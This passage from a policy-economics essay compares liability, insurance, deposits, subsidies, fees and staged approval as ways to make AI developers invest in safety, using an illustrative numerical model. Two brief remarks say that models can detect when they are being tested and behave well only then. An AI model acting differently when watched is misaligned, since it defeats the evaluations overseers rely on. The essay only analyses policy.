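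Trout finds insurance most promising for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a product's customers, because market pressure does least to prevent them. Policies usually exclude such risks, so he thinks governments would have to create the market with a narrow insurance mandate. He recommends a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual, owned by its policyholders. He would not let a developer meet the mandate through a pure captive, an insurer that the developer owns. A mutual could have a similar weakness, because if most of its members thought safety work was useless, they would see no reason to reward it with lower premiums.

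Insurers have a mixed record on safety in other industries. Trout describes some that funded safety research and enforced their own safety codes, and others that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged them to hide information. He thinks insurance works best alongside liability without fault. This is compatible with the case for negligence if the insurer charges careful developers less, because the discount rewards care directly, as the negligence standard would.

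Rival developers could supervise one another instead. Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), one of several market-based proposals that Trout cites, proposes that the leading developers jointly pay any damages the responsible firm could not. Ten firms with $50 billion each could together pay $500 billion, and each would have a reason to watch the others.

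Shared liability could backfire if the firms have no power over one another, because each would stand to lose everything from a rival's mistake, just as in a final catastrophe. In the example with ten developers, each one's safety spending would again fall from $1.39 billion to $0.90 billion. Shared liability therefore needs to come with powers such as a right to inspect other firms or exclude a careless one from a common insurance pool. If one of the firms is a fatalist, its rivals could use those powers to insist on safety work that it would never choose.

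### A deposit that a developer can lose before any harm

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan proposes that developers put up money before they deploy an advanced system. The money would either be held by an independent custodian or back a catastrophe bond. A developer would get it back after deploying safely, but would lose it for deploying without independent safety certification, whether or not any harm followed.

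This threat does not require a court to survive the catastrophe, and it does not depend on the developer's view of safety work. If certification requires the $4.38 billion safety programme, a fatalist that intends to deploy will pay for it when the deposit exceeds $4.38 billion. Under negligence, damages had to be ten times as large to have the same effect, because the fatalist saw only a one-in-ten chance of paying them.

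The deposit must be much larger if it is also meant to stop developers from deploying too early. In Tan's model, two players race for a prize that only one can win, and each loses D in a catastrophe. The leader's private penalty must be 2D, the players' combined loss, to make it wait as long as society would want. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit enough to cover global ruin, but notes that a smaller deposit would still delay deployment somewhat.

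His formula may overstate the deposit, because under it the developer pays only if the system turns out to be misaligned. In the scheme he describes, the developer forfeits the deposit whenever it deploys without certification. A penalty that is certain needs to equal only the expected loss to both players. If the chance of misalignment is 10%, the deposit would fall from 2D to 0.2D. For a total loss of $1,000 billion, that is a drop from $1,000 billion to $100 billion, which is still more than most companies could pay.

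A developer might also decide that winning the race is worth losing the deposit. Tan therefore combines the deposit with an agreement to share the winner's gains, so that coming second is less disastrous. The scheme also relies on the certifier. If nobody can tell whether a system is safe, an honest certifier would refuse every application, and the deposit would effectively ban any developer unwilling to lose it. A lenient certifier would return the deposit for work that achieves nothing.

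### Does liability discourage developers from looking for danger?

A company that investigates the dangers of its product creates records that may help victims prove that the product harmed them or that the company knew of the danger. Proof that it knew can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that liability therefore discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Makers of cars or chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can require them to test and report. He sees no comparable regime for AI, even though society depends on developers to discover what their systems might do.

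Liability gives developers a reason not to collect evidence about how well safety work prevents accidents. A study showing that a $1 billion programme would have prevented an accident also documents the developer's failure to run it. This is especially harmful if developers already underestimate safety work, because they need that evidence to correct the mistake.

Strict liability would only partly solve this problem. Victims would no longer need to prove carelessness, but evidence of it could still increase their damages, and the developer would have even more reason to hide the cause of an accident. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that lets anyone download its model instead of running it on its own servers, which would make it harder for victims of a cyberattack to show which model the attacker had used. A negligence rule could discourage this because a court could treat the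 riskier release as careless, but strict liability has no such check.

Negligence law can also penalise a developer for failing to look for problems. Several lawsuits against OpenAI allege that it rushed its safety testing to release a model sooner. A developer with no test results would have little to show a jury. But the most useful tests in court are those a model passes, so a developer could run many familiar tests while avoiding open-ended searches for new kinds of failure, which may matter most in a catastrophe.

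Ramakrishnan suggests several changes that legislatures could make:

- A developer that harmed someone would pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident.
- It would also pay more if it had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for this failure.
- A developer that caused a catastrophe would face penalties if it had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm.

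The penalty for skipping a precaution that a rival takes would work particularly well on a fatalistic developer, because developers that believe in safety work would in effect set the standard it had to meet. The penalty would fail if every developer were equally fatalistic, because no rival would set a higher standard.

Ramakrishnan doubts that even these changes would overcome the incentive to stay ignorant. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and to give independent parties the power to check that work before any harm occurs. A fatalist could not escape this duty by arguing that the work was pointless, but someone else would have to decide which work was worth requiring.

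## Can subsidies alone correct it?

A developer receives a subsidy before any harm occurs, so it gives an incentive even to a firm that could never pay the damages. But the developer still chooses how much safety work to buy at the lower price, and one that believes misalignment cannot be prevented may buy none.

### The rate that restores the best budget

When the state pays a fraction σ of safety spending, the developer minimises its own part of the bill plus its own expected loss:

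(1 − σ) × x + β × p_d(x) × h

In the worked example, it then chooses:

x = ln(80θβ / (1 − σ)), or zero if that is negative

Society's best budget is ln 80, or $4.38 billion. The developer chooses that amount when 1 − σ equals θβ, so the right subsidy rate is:

σ = 1 − θβ

The developer counts only the fraction θβ of what a dollar of safety work is worth to society. It buys the right amount if it also pays only that fraction of the price. The table shows the result when it bears 5% of the harm. (The figures are again illustrative arithmetic.)

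| Perceived effectiveness (θ) | Subsidy rate for the best budget | Rate above which it spends anything | Developer pays ($bn) | State pays ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0% | 0.22 | 4.16 |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.11 | 4.27 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 60% | 0.02 | 4.36 |
| 0.01 | 99.95% | 96% | 0.002 | 4.38 |
| 0 | None below 100% | None below 100% | – | – |

A moderate subsidy increases safety spending only by developers with some faith in safety work. A 50% rate adds $0.69 billion to the safety budget of any developer that already spends something, but adds nothing if θ is 0.1. A complete fatalist would be indifferent to doing safety work even if it were free. If the state paid more than the full cost, the fatalist would profit from every dollar of spending it claimed, so it would want to claim as much as possible.

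The state can't observe θ, so it will probably set the wrong rate. If it gives a 95% subsidy to a developer whose θ is 0.1, the developer spends $2.08 billion on safety, and society's expected cost is $6.7 billion above the minimum. If it gives a 99.5% subsidy to a developer with an accurate view, the developer spends too much, $6.68 billion, but this wastes only $1.4 billion. Setting the rate too high therefore costs less here than setting it too low, provided that the money is actually spent on safety.

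Much smaller subsidies can be enough when a developer must buy either a whole safety programme or none of it. A developer with a θ of 0.7 valued the $3 billion programme in the earlier example at $2.8 billion, so it would buy the programme with a subsidy of 7%. At a θ of 0.1, the subsidy would have to be about 87%.

### A subsidy can encourage a bad release

Unlike strict liability, a subsidy for safety work makes it cheaper to release a dangerous system. Without a subsidy, a developer that has an accurate view and bears 5% of the harm releases any system worth more than $3.4 billion to it. With a 95% subsidy, it pays $0.22 billion for safety work and expects to lose $1.05 billion of its own in a catastrophe. It therefore releases any system worth more than $1.27 billion to it, even though society gains only from systems worth more than $25.4 billion.

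The subsidy still helps if the developer would have released the system anyway. Suppose a system is worth $15 billion to the developer and nothing extra to anyone else. Releasing it leaves society $26.4 billion worse off without the subsidy and $10.4 billion worse off with it. But if the system were worth only $2 billion to the developer, the developer would release it only with the subsidy, and the release would leave society $23.4 billion worse off.

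*When is AI safety research harmful* makes the same point about research. The people who decide on deployment will probably accept more risk than is best for society, up to some limit. Safety research that brings the risk just below that limit can therefore trigger a release.

Economists call this risk compensation. The classic example is a 1975 study by Peltzman, who argued that drivers largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, asks when an AI laboratory would do the same. In the model, other people do an amount S of safety work, and the laboratory then chooses a level of capability, C. It values survival without the AI at k and a catastrophe at zero, so its expected value is:

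e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The first term is the chance of survival. The laboratory's best choice of capability is C = S − k, or zero if that is negative. When k is 1, a laboratory with one unit of safety work chooses a C of 0 and takes no risk. If safety work doubles to two units, it chooses a C of 1 and its chance of survival falls to 61%. If safety work doubles again, it chooses a C of 3 and the chance falls to 47%. Safety work makes each unit of capability less dangerous, but the laboratory adds so much capability in response that its total risk rises.

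This result holds only if the laboratory prefers life without the AI to a catastrophe, and fear of catastrophe keeps its capabilities far below the level it would otherwise choose. If no capability above 3 were worth having, the laboratory would stop there, and raising safety work from four units to eight would lift its chance of survival from 47% to 69%. Trammell compares this to aviation. Nobody would fly if aeroplanes crashed as often as the first prototypes did, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying popular. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from reckless flying.

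A reader of the post replied that AI developers were not showing "meaningful restraint". If they always go as fast as they can, safety work can't make them go faster. The reader added that much safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer will press ahead. Trammell agreed there was little restraint at the time, but expected more of it once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

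The reply seems weaker now than it was in 2024. In its registration statement, which Gan cites, Anthropic says it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that safety measures could keep pace. A developer that waits for safety measures will probably release sooner if somebody else pays for them. Subsidies may still do more good than harm. Trammell points out that efforts to make systems safer, where their effects have been measured, usually achieve some of what was intended, partly because people take time to adjust.

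A developer that thinks subsidised safety work achieves nothing has no reason to take more risk because of it. In the worked example, a complete fatalist releases only systems worth more than $5 billion, with or without free safety work. Society therefore keeps the whole benefit of the work, if the state can get it done.

### Four ways to pay for safety work

The formula assumes that the state can recognise safety spending. How much that matters depends on what the state pays for.

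| Form of subsidy | What the state must measure | Effect on a complete fatalist | How capability work could pass as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing costs | Spending on safety | None, unless the work also sells | The developer bills ordinary training as safety work |
| Paying for verified results | Whether a system meets a target | Strong, if it expects to pass | A more capable model scores better without being safer |
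| Buying research outright | Quality of the research, and its use by developers | The research gets done, but the fatalist may ignore it | Researchers justify capability projects by their safety uses |
| Granting computing power | What the chips are doing | Little, unless the state controls their use | The developer moves its own chips to capability research |

**Sharing costs** gives developers the strongest incentive to relabel other work as safety work. At a 95% subsidy rate, a developer that passes off a $1 billion training run as safety work saves $950 million. The state would struggle to check the claim. Anthropic plans its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to the registration statement that Gan quotes. It estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety, based on best-effort labels for a single week.

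Honest labels would not fully solve the problem, because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. Gan tests this by having a regulator set each use's share of computing power before it knows how safety research works. In ten of the 13 cases, safety work does not advance capability, and the regulator's rule leaves the risk within 0.28 percentage points of the best comparable rule. In the other three, where it does, the gap reaches 5.9 points in the main scenario. The regulator can close that gap by learning whether safety work speeds up capability, but learning whether safety research is unproductive does not narrow it.

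A fatalist will spend more on safety work that customers value if the state shares the cost. In the earlier example, where safety spending also brought in up to $3 billion of sales, a 95% subsidy would raise the fatalist's budget from $1.10 billion to $4.09 billion, close to the best level for society. The subsidy would solve most of the problem if the same work also prevented catastrophes, even if the developer still believed that misalignment cannot be prevented. But if the work only improved the product, for example by making chatbots more polite, the state would have spent $3.9 billion without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

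**Paying for verified results** avoids disputes over what counts as safety spending. A complete fatalist would carry out the $4.38 billion programme for any prize above that amount, as long as it expected to pass the test. A developer with an accurate view would need a prize of only about $2.05 billion, because it also values the lower risk. The state should pay whether or not the developer releases the system, because otherwise the prize would become another reason to release it.

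The prize's weakness is its test, because models can learn to recognise when they are being tested and no existing test measures the chance of catastrophe. The prize also gives little incentive to a developer that doubts it can pass. Like near-miss damages, it works best on a developer that doubts only its ability to control future systems.

**Buying research outright** means paying universities, independent institutes or contractors to do it. There is a good economic reason for this even if every developer has accurate beliefs. Trout explains that companies tend to do too little basic research because it has large upfront costs and other firms can use the benefits for free. It is unclear how much of the needed safety research is basic and how much is gradual improvement of existing methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for faster public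 and private investment because spending on capabilities still outpaces spending on safety.

However, public research can displace private research. If the two are perfect substitutes in the worked example, a developer with an accurate view would cut its own safety budget by a dollar for every public dollar, until the state had spent $1.39 billion and the developer nothing. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* likewise argues that funding work is much less useful if an AI laboratory might produce it a few months later anyway. A fatalist developer has no safety budget to cut, so every public dollar adds to total safety spending.

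A developer who believes misalignment cannot be prevented may not use the results of subsidized safety research. Even a free method can be expensive to use if it slows a model down or requires more staff for monitoring. Unless the law requires developers to use safety methods, subsidies are therefore most effective when they fund methods that cost little to adopt.

**Granting computing power** may not increase safety work, although it seems to solve the problem of what to measure, since chips are easier to count than research. A developer that receives chips for safety can move the chips it already used for safety to something else. Anthropic calls its own computing power "a single, fungible pool". If the grant is smaller than the amount of computing power the developer already used for safety, all of the added power might therefore go to capability research, even if the developer met every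 condition attached to the granted chips.

Gan notes that cloud companies can tell whether their chips are training a model or serving customers, but that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder. The Singapore document lists hardware that would let companies prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing trade secrets. It describes such hardware as a direction for research, so the state can't yet rely on it.

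### Which developer should get the money?

A subsidy to one developer also changes what its rivals do. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance relative to its rivals makes a developer more likely to win the race. A disaster destroys the prize and harms everyone. The subsidy lowers the price of computing power for both purposes.

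If the developers are identical, lowering the price for all of them makes disaster less likely only if safety improves faster than rising performance makes it harder to achieve. Otherwise, the state would do better to raise the price.

If one developer receives a subsidy so large that nobody else can compete, disaster can become extremely unlikely. That developer can then stop worrying about speed and spend its cheap computing power on safety. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely, because rivals may spend less on safety to keep up. Even the large subsidy might fail if the developer wanted better performance for its own sake, since the model assumes that the prize does not grow with performance.

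Jensen and colleagues also examine developers that disagree about how much safety costs. They call a developer "safety-conscious" if it believes that safety is expensive to achieve. In their example, the safety-conscious developer is right, and the other is overconfident and underestimates the cost. It is better to subsidise the safety-conscious developer if the underestimate is large enough. If it is modest, subsidising the overconfident developer can be better, provided that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

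This does not mean that subsidies should go to developers that believe misalignment cannot be prevented. A developer that believes safety is expensive still believes that money can buy it, and may spend more for that reason. The model's equations imply that, at a given level of performance, a developer that expected almost no safety from its spending would buy almost none.

*Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, from Jensen's series of posts about the model, reaches a different answer when a developer's concern for safety comes from expecting to lose more in a disaster, much like having a higher β. In most of its cases, it is safer to charge that developer more for computing power than its rival, because a cautious developer protects its safety work when prices rise, while a careless one cuts safety first.

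Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of assumptions but did not prove that they always hold, so there may be exceptions. Making computing power cheaper is a risky way to improve safety. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, says that changing prices alone does not look especially promising, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably be much better. Such a discount is a payment for verified results, so its effectiveness would be limited by the quality of the audit.

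### Should customers or capability research give up computing power?

A developer can't quickly buy all the chips that a larger safety programme needs, so it must take some from other work. In the scenario introduced earlier, Gan asks whether they should come from customers or capability research. Taking them from customers reduces the services those customers receive but leaves the pace of development unchanged. Taking them from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also keeps existing dangerous systems in use for longer and makes customers wait for better ones.

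In the main scenario, moving computing power to safety reduces the total danger by 25% more when it comes from capability research than when the same amount comes from customers. But slowing development can also hurt customers more. The best source depends on how much of the developer's computing power customers could use once capability research ended. If they could use more than 63.5% of it, delay would hurt them a lot, and they should give up some services now. If they could use less, capability research should contribute as well.

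The timing of safety work matters more than its source in this scenario. Both changes in the table cost customers the same 11.5% as the programme described earlier. The last column assumes that customers could not use the computing power that capability research eventually frees.

| Policy | Risk if only customers give up computing power | Risk if capability research may also give some up |
|---|---|---|
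| No change | 75% | 75% |
| Constant share for safety | 57.7% | 54.8% |
| Share changes over time, with most safety work early | 51.0% | 50.1% |

If the risk without any change is 25% instead of 75%, the early programme paid for by customers lowers it to 14%. The 63.5% threshold stays the same.

The threshold is sensitive to other assumptions. If capability research uses more than 64% of computing power, the developer loses less by taking computing power from research than from customers, however much customers could use later, because losing a little then slows research less. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's internal use, so the share for research could still be below 64%. The threshold varies even more, from 43%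 to far above 100%, with the assumption about how quickly extra services lose value to customers.

A safety subsidy lets the developer choose where the computing power for safety work comes from. Gan infers that Anthropic already sells customers less computing power than they would buy, in order to keep more for research. If so, a subsidy might lead Anthropic to cut services to customers rather than capability research, even when slowing that research would be better for society. The state could prevent this by making the subsidy conditional on a limit on capability research.

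If safety research is less than about 16% as productive as the scenario assumes, taking computing power from customers reduces the danger more than taking it from capability research. If nobody learns anything from safety research, taking computing power from capability research increases the danger, because people are exposed to each dangerous system for longer. A complete fatalist could therefore see a subsidised slowdown as harmful as well as wasteful. That conclusion depends on Gan's main assumption that the danger ends once development is complete, which someone who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable is unlikely to accept.

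### Subsidies compared with audits and fines

Tsoy compares subsidies with audits and fines in the model of an AI supplier and the competing businesses that use its product. In the model, audits that enforce a minimum level of safety never reduce safety investment, and fines for accidents increase it. Neither requires public money beyond the cost of administration. But both reduce profits, and a very strict standard could drive the supplier out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but the public pays for them.

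The effect of a subsidy depends on who receives it. When the supplier does more safety work, the businesses do less. If the businesses are still doing some, a subsidy to the supplier only replaces their work, so the state should subsidise the businesses instead. If they have stopped, only a subsidy to the supplier increases the total amount of safety work. Because the businesses also benefit from a safer model, the state could recover part of that subsidy by taxing the industry.

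Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that enforcement is perfect and that every company knows what safety work achieves. Of the three policies, only the audited minimum standard would be likely to change the behavior of a completely fatalistic company, which would meet the standard if it could not sell its product otherwise.

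## How would a subsidy and partial liability have to be set together?

A subsidy large enough to correct safety spending can leave a developer too willing to release dangerous systems. Full liability makes a developer who doubts that safety work is effective hold back systems that would benefit society. A government that uses both can set the liability to discourage dangerous releases and the subsidy to offset the excess caution that liability causes.

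No published model seems to combine a subsidy and partial liability with the belief that misalignment cannot be prevented. Tsoy's model, described earlier, comes closest because an extension of it also makes the AI supplier liable for accidents, though this changes the results little. But the model leaves out mistaken beliefs and catastrophes. The rates calculated here therefore come from the worked example and are illustrations, not recommendations.

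### Solving for both rates

The developer decides how much to spend on safety and whether to release the system. Liability affects both decisions, while the subsidy mainly affects spending. The government can therefore use liability to correct the release decision, then choose the subsidy that produces the right safety budget at that level of liability.

A developer with a θ of 0.1 thinks safety work is a tenth as effective as it really is. At society's best budget of $4.38 billion, the true risk is 2.1% and the expected harm is $21 billion, but the developer puts them at 9.21% and $92.1 billion. Under full liability, a careful release would therefore look to the developer more than three times as costly as it is.

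Society gains from releasing any system worth more than $25.4 billion, which is the expected harm plus the safety budget. Suppose that the developer captures all the benefits of the system. It will make the right decision about release if its own expected cost is also $25.4 billion:

β × 92.1 + (1 − σ) × 4.38 = 21 + 4.38

It will choose the right safety budget if the subsidy follows the rule derived earlier:

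σ = 1 − θβ

When θ is 0.1, the developer pays a fraction 0.1β of the safety bill. Putting this into the first equation gives 92.5β = 25.4, so β is about 0.27. The developer already bears 5% of the harm through its own losses, so the law must add a liability share of about 22%. The developer then pays about 3% of the safety bill, and the subsidy covers the other 97%.

With these rates, the developer spends $4.38 billion on safety, of which the state pays $4.26 billion. It releases a system worth $80 billion, which full liability would have kept off the market, and society gains $54.6 billion. It holds back a system worth $15 billion, which it would have released under a subsidy alone.

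The table gives the rates for other beliefs. Its second column shows how valuable a system would have to be for the developer to release it under full liability, if a subsidy had already corrected the developer's safety budget.

| Perceived effectiveness (θ) | Releases under full liability if worth more than ($bn) | Share of harm borne (β) | Liability share (λ) | Subsidy rate (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
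| 1 | 25.4 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62.7 | 40% | 35% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 81.3 | 31% | 26% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 92.5 | 27% | 22% | 97% |
| 0 | 100 | 25% | 20% | None below 100% |

The right β is the true cost of a careful release, $25.4 billion, divided by the cost in the second column. This β falls steeply as the developer goes from an accurate view to moderate doubt, then hardly changes as doubt grows. A complete fatalist would make the right release decision at a β of 25%, but only if something other than a subsidy made it take the right care.

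These rates also depend on how much of the risk safety work can prevent. If it could remove only four of the ten points of risk instead of eight, the developer with a θ of 0.1 would be less mistaken about the risk that remains. It should then bear 67% of the harm and receive a subsidy of 93%. A legislature that set one liability share for all AI systems would set it too high or too low for some of them, even if it knew exactly what each developer believed.

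### Reasons to make developers pay for only part of the harm

Partial liability normally looks like a mistake because firms that pay for only part of the harm from their failures take too little care, as in the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*.

In the worked example, partial liability weakens the developer's incentive to take care, and the subsidy makes up for this. Partial liability also weakens the deterrent to release, but this needs no correction because it offsets the developer's overestimate of the remaining danger. If better evidence convinced the developer that misalignment can be prevented, partial liability would no longer be right.

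The disagreement that Franzoni studies gives another reason. The developer with a θ of 0.1 expects each $100 of promised damages to cost it $9.21, while a victim with an accurate view expects to receive $2.10. If the developer paid the victim $5 in advance in exchange for a $100 cut in damages, both would be better off by their own estimates. But potential victims of an AI catastrophe can't negotiate with the developer, so a cut in liability would leave them with more of the loss unless the state compensated them. At a liability share of 22%, other people would bear an expected harm of $20 billion and could expect only $4.7 billion in damages.

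Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason for partial liability that doesn't depend on mistaken beliefs. (Gans is a different economist from Gan, whose models of computing power appeared earlier.) In his model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown vulnerabilities. The bank repairs those it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in. A regulator can let the bank use a new AI model for a period before the attacker can, and liability determines how hard the bank works during that period.

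Stronger liability makes the bank repair more. But an attacker who expects those repairs will hurry to strike first, so the bank's extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents. A longer period of exclusive access reduces this problem, because the bank can make repairs while the attacker is still locked out. In the main case Gans studies, full liability is best if this period is long enough. If delaying wider access is expensive, the regulator may do better with a shorter period and partial liability.

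This result concerns misuse by an attacker, and liability in the model governs how much care the bank takes, not how much an AI developer takes. A misalignment accident might involve no opponent that hurries in response to repairs. The result still matters for policy because a regulator that changes the time allowed for preparation should also reconsider the liability share.

### When the developer captures only part of the benefit

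In the calculation, the developer captures the full value of its system. If customers and other firms receive half the benefits, the developer will hold back some systems that society should want. The government can correct this by halving the developer's share of the harm.

For the developer with a θ of 0.1, β falls from 27% to about 14%, the liability share falls from 22% to 9%, and the subsidy rises to nearly 99%. If the developer captured less than 18% of the benefits, its own losses would be enough to deter release, so there would be no reason to add liability. Even a developer with an accurate view should bear only half of the harm if it captures half of the benefits, with a 50% subsidy to restore its safety budget.

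In *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, Nottingham sets out the argument that AI companies can't afford expensive liability because they don't capture all the value they create. She also gives the reply that if the state treats the companies as ordinary profit-maximising businesses, it can calculate the liability and the subsidy openly instead of subsidising risk by accident.

The worked example supports that reply. Halving the developer's share of the harm is worth twice as much to the developer if a catastrophe would do twice as much damage, even if the system is no more useful. A payment for the benefits to other people would not favour the more dangerous system, but the state would have to estimate those benefits, which may be as hard as estimating the risk.

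### When the developer can't pay its share

To bear 27% of the harm, the developer must be able to lose $274 billion, including $50 billion of its own losses. If it can lose at most $100 billion, or 10% of the harm, a 99% subsidy still produces the right safety budget, because a higher subsidy can make up for the missing liability. But the developer would then release any system worth more than $9.3 billion to it.

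In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua reach a related conclusion about products that can act partly on their own, such as self-driving cars. They assume an extreme risk of large-scale harm makes full liability impractical. Courts can then charge companies more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents, which discourages them from making products too autonomous. A well-designed liability rule can also lead companies to do the right research on general risks, but it can't fully correct research aimed at the extreme risk. In the later version of the paper, they add that regulation limiting that risk can do better.

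The government could instead charge the developer a fee before release. In the example, a fee of $16.1 billion would raise the cost of release from $9.3 billion to the right level, provided the developer could still lose $100 billion after paying it. Like the deposit proposed in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the fee would work even if a catastrophe left no courts to collect damages, but the developer would not get it back.

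Trout (2024) proposes a fee of this kind in his AI Disaster Insurance Program. Developers who trained models with more than a certain amount of effective computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run that reflected its risk. The programme combines this fee with liability, risk modelling and safety research, so it has most of the parts the worked example needs. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective computing power, which is easier to measure than danger. But a fee based only on computing power would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one, so encouraging care would require a separate subsidy or standard.

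A charge on AI capacity can also have unwanted effects elsewhere. Pinter extends his model of AI agents that divert computing capacity from useful work to an economy with two sectors, such as software and consumer devices. When AI capacity in the device sector grows, its agents divert more, but the sector also makes more devices. Software becomes relatively scarce, so its price rises and software agents have more reason to do useful work. In his numerical example, total diversion falls. A small charge on capacity in one sector raises welfare, but a charge in the other lowers it. Pinter chose this example to show what is possible, so a government can't use it to decide which sector to charge.

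### Developers would have a reason to feign fatalism

The table of rates is useful only if the government knows what each developer believes. If it relied on what developers said, they would profit from claiming to be fatalists, because a lower θ brings both a larger subsidy and a smaller share of the harm.

A developer with an accurate view would expect to pay $25.4 billion for safety work and damages under the subsidy and liability rates meant for it. If it falsely claimed a θ of 0.1, it would expect to pay only $5.7 billion, a saving of $19.7 billion. It would also be too willing to release, since any system worth more than $5.7 billion would now be profitable.

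But a developer that says safety work hardly helps is also saying that its system has a 9.2% chance of causing a catastrophe even after it spends $4.38 billion on precautions. A regulator could refuse to let it release the system, and victims could use the statement in court. Internal forecasts might expose the lie, but only if managers wrote them down before they knew they could gain from pessimism.

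The government can also reduce the developer's gain from lying about its belief by using a release fee instead of liability. Suppose the developer bears only its own losses, 5% of the harm, and the state sets both the subsidy and the fee to suit the belief the developer states. The right fee is then between $20.4 billion and $24.1 billion for every θ from 0 to 1. A developer with an accurate view would gain $3.6 billion by claiming a θ of 0.1, compared with $19.7 billion under liability. Beliefs matter less because the developer pays most of the cost whether or not harm occurs, so less of its expected cost depends on its own estimate of the risk.

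The drawback of a fee is that the state has to estimate the risk itself. The fee is only as accurate as that estimate, whereas damages depend on what actually happens.

### Why staged approval can succeed where taxes fail

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies hidden beliefs in a formal model. A single developer can sell an AI system to everyone at once or test it first on a limited group of users. The test may reveal how harmful the system is, and the developer can then withdraw it. Using the system harms people who did not choose to use it, and the harm grows with the number of users. The developer bears little or none of this harm and is more optimistic about it than the rest of society.

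Such a developer tests its system on too many people. The best size for a test depends on how valuable the information is compared with the expected harm from testing. The developer ignores most of that harm, underestimates the rest and expects the results to be good.

One of the two taxes that Guerreiro and colleagues consider is a tax on actual harm, which works like strict liability. It leads to the best outcome if the developer and society agree about the risk. But an optimistic developer underestimates what it will have to pay, and one that expects no harm ignores the tax completely.

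The other tax equals the harm to the public that the regulator expects, plus a correction for the developer's misjudgement of its own exposure. When the developer first releases or tests the system, the tax must also correct for the developer's excessive hopes about what the test will show. This works if the regulator knows what the developer believes. If beliefs are private, developers pretend to be pessimists because pessimists pay less. A single tax rate for every developer is better than nothing, but it leads optimists to test on too many people and pessimists on too few.

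Staged approval avoids the problem because the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. The regulator first limits the number of users to the number society would choose. Every developer in the model wants to sell at least that many licences, so they all stop at the limit. After the test, the regulator either allows general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. This produces the best outcome for society, even when developers have limited liability. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a company voluntarily limiting deployment to learn about the risks.

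In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) concluded instead that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough. When testing was cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability came close to the best outcome, even if liability was limited. The case for approval without liability therefore depends on details of the model that changed between the two versions.

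The later result is hard to apply to fatalists mainly because it assumes developers are optimists, the most pessimistic of whom agrees with society about the risk. A developer with a θ of 0.1 thinks a careful release is more than four times as dangerous as it is. Approval can stop a developer from releasing a system, but it can't make an unwilling developer release one.

Partial liability can solve this problem. If the liability share β is 27% or less, the developer with a θ of 0.1 wants to release every system that society should want released, and perhaps some others that the regulator can reject. The 27% is then a ceiling instead of an exact target. For a complete fatalist the ceiling is about 25%, or 21% if it has to pay for all of its safety spending itself. A government that required approval could therefore keep the liability share low for everyone without finding out which developers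 were fatalists.

Approval also requires a test that can reveal the danger in time to act on it. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer can withdraw the system and that a withdrawn system does no further harm. If release is irreversible, their best policy is simply to approve or forbid it based on the regulator's current estimate of the risk. A limited trial would also reveal little about a model that behaved well because it detected the trial.

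Their model has no safety budget, so it can't be used to work out how large a subsidy should be. But in a footnote they describe a subsidy that works whatever the developer believes. The state pays it only to developers that choose the test size that is best for society, and makes it large enough for every developer to accept. The same idea applies to safety work if the state pays for completing a particular programme instead of covering a share of whatever the developer chooses to spend.

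### What it costs to set the rates wrongly

If the state shares costs at a fixed rate, it will sometimes misjudge a developer's belief. With β held at 0.27, the right subsidy is 97% for a developer with a θ of 0.1 and 73% for one with an accurate view. If only safety spending is considered, using the wrong one of these rates costs society $1.4 billion if it is too high and $6.7 billion if it is too low, the same as with a subsidy alone.

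Liability makes no difference here because the loss depends only on the ratio m between the developer's actual θ and the θ that the state assumes:

extra cost in billions of dollars = ln(m) + 1/m − 1

Small mistakes cost society little. If the state is wrong by a factor of two, the loss is $0.2 billion when the subsidy is too high and $0.3 billion when it is too low. If the state thinks a developer is equally likely to have a θ of 1 or 0.1, it should choose a subsidy of about 95%, which is much closer to the rate for the doubter. The average loss would then be about $0.55 billion, provided that developers spend the money on real safety work.

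The release decision can produce much larger losses. With the subsidy and liability share designed for a θ of 0.1, a developer with an accurate view would release a system worth $6 billion. The expected harm and safety work would cost society $26.8 billion, a net loss of $20.8 billion. If the state instead imposed full liability without a subsidy on the developer with a θ of 0.1, that developer would release only systems worth more than $95 billion. It would hold back the $80 billion system, costing society $54.6 billion.

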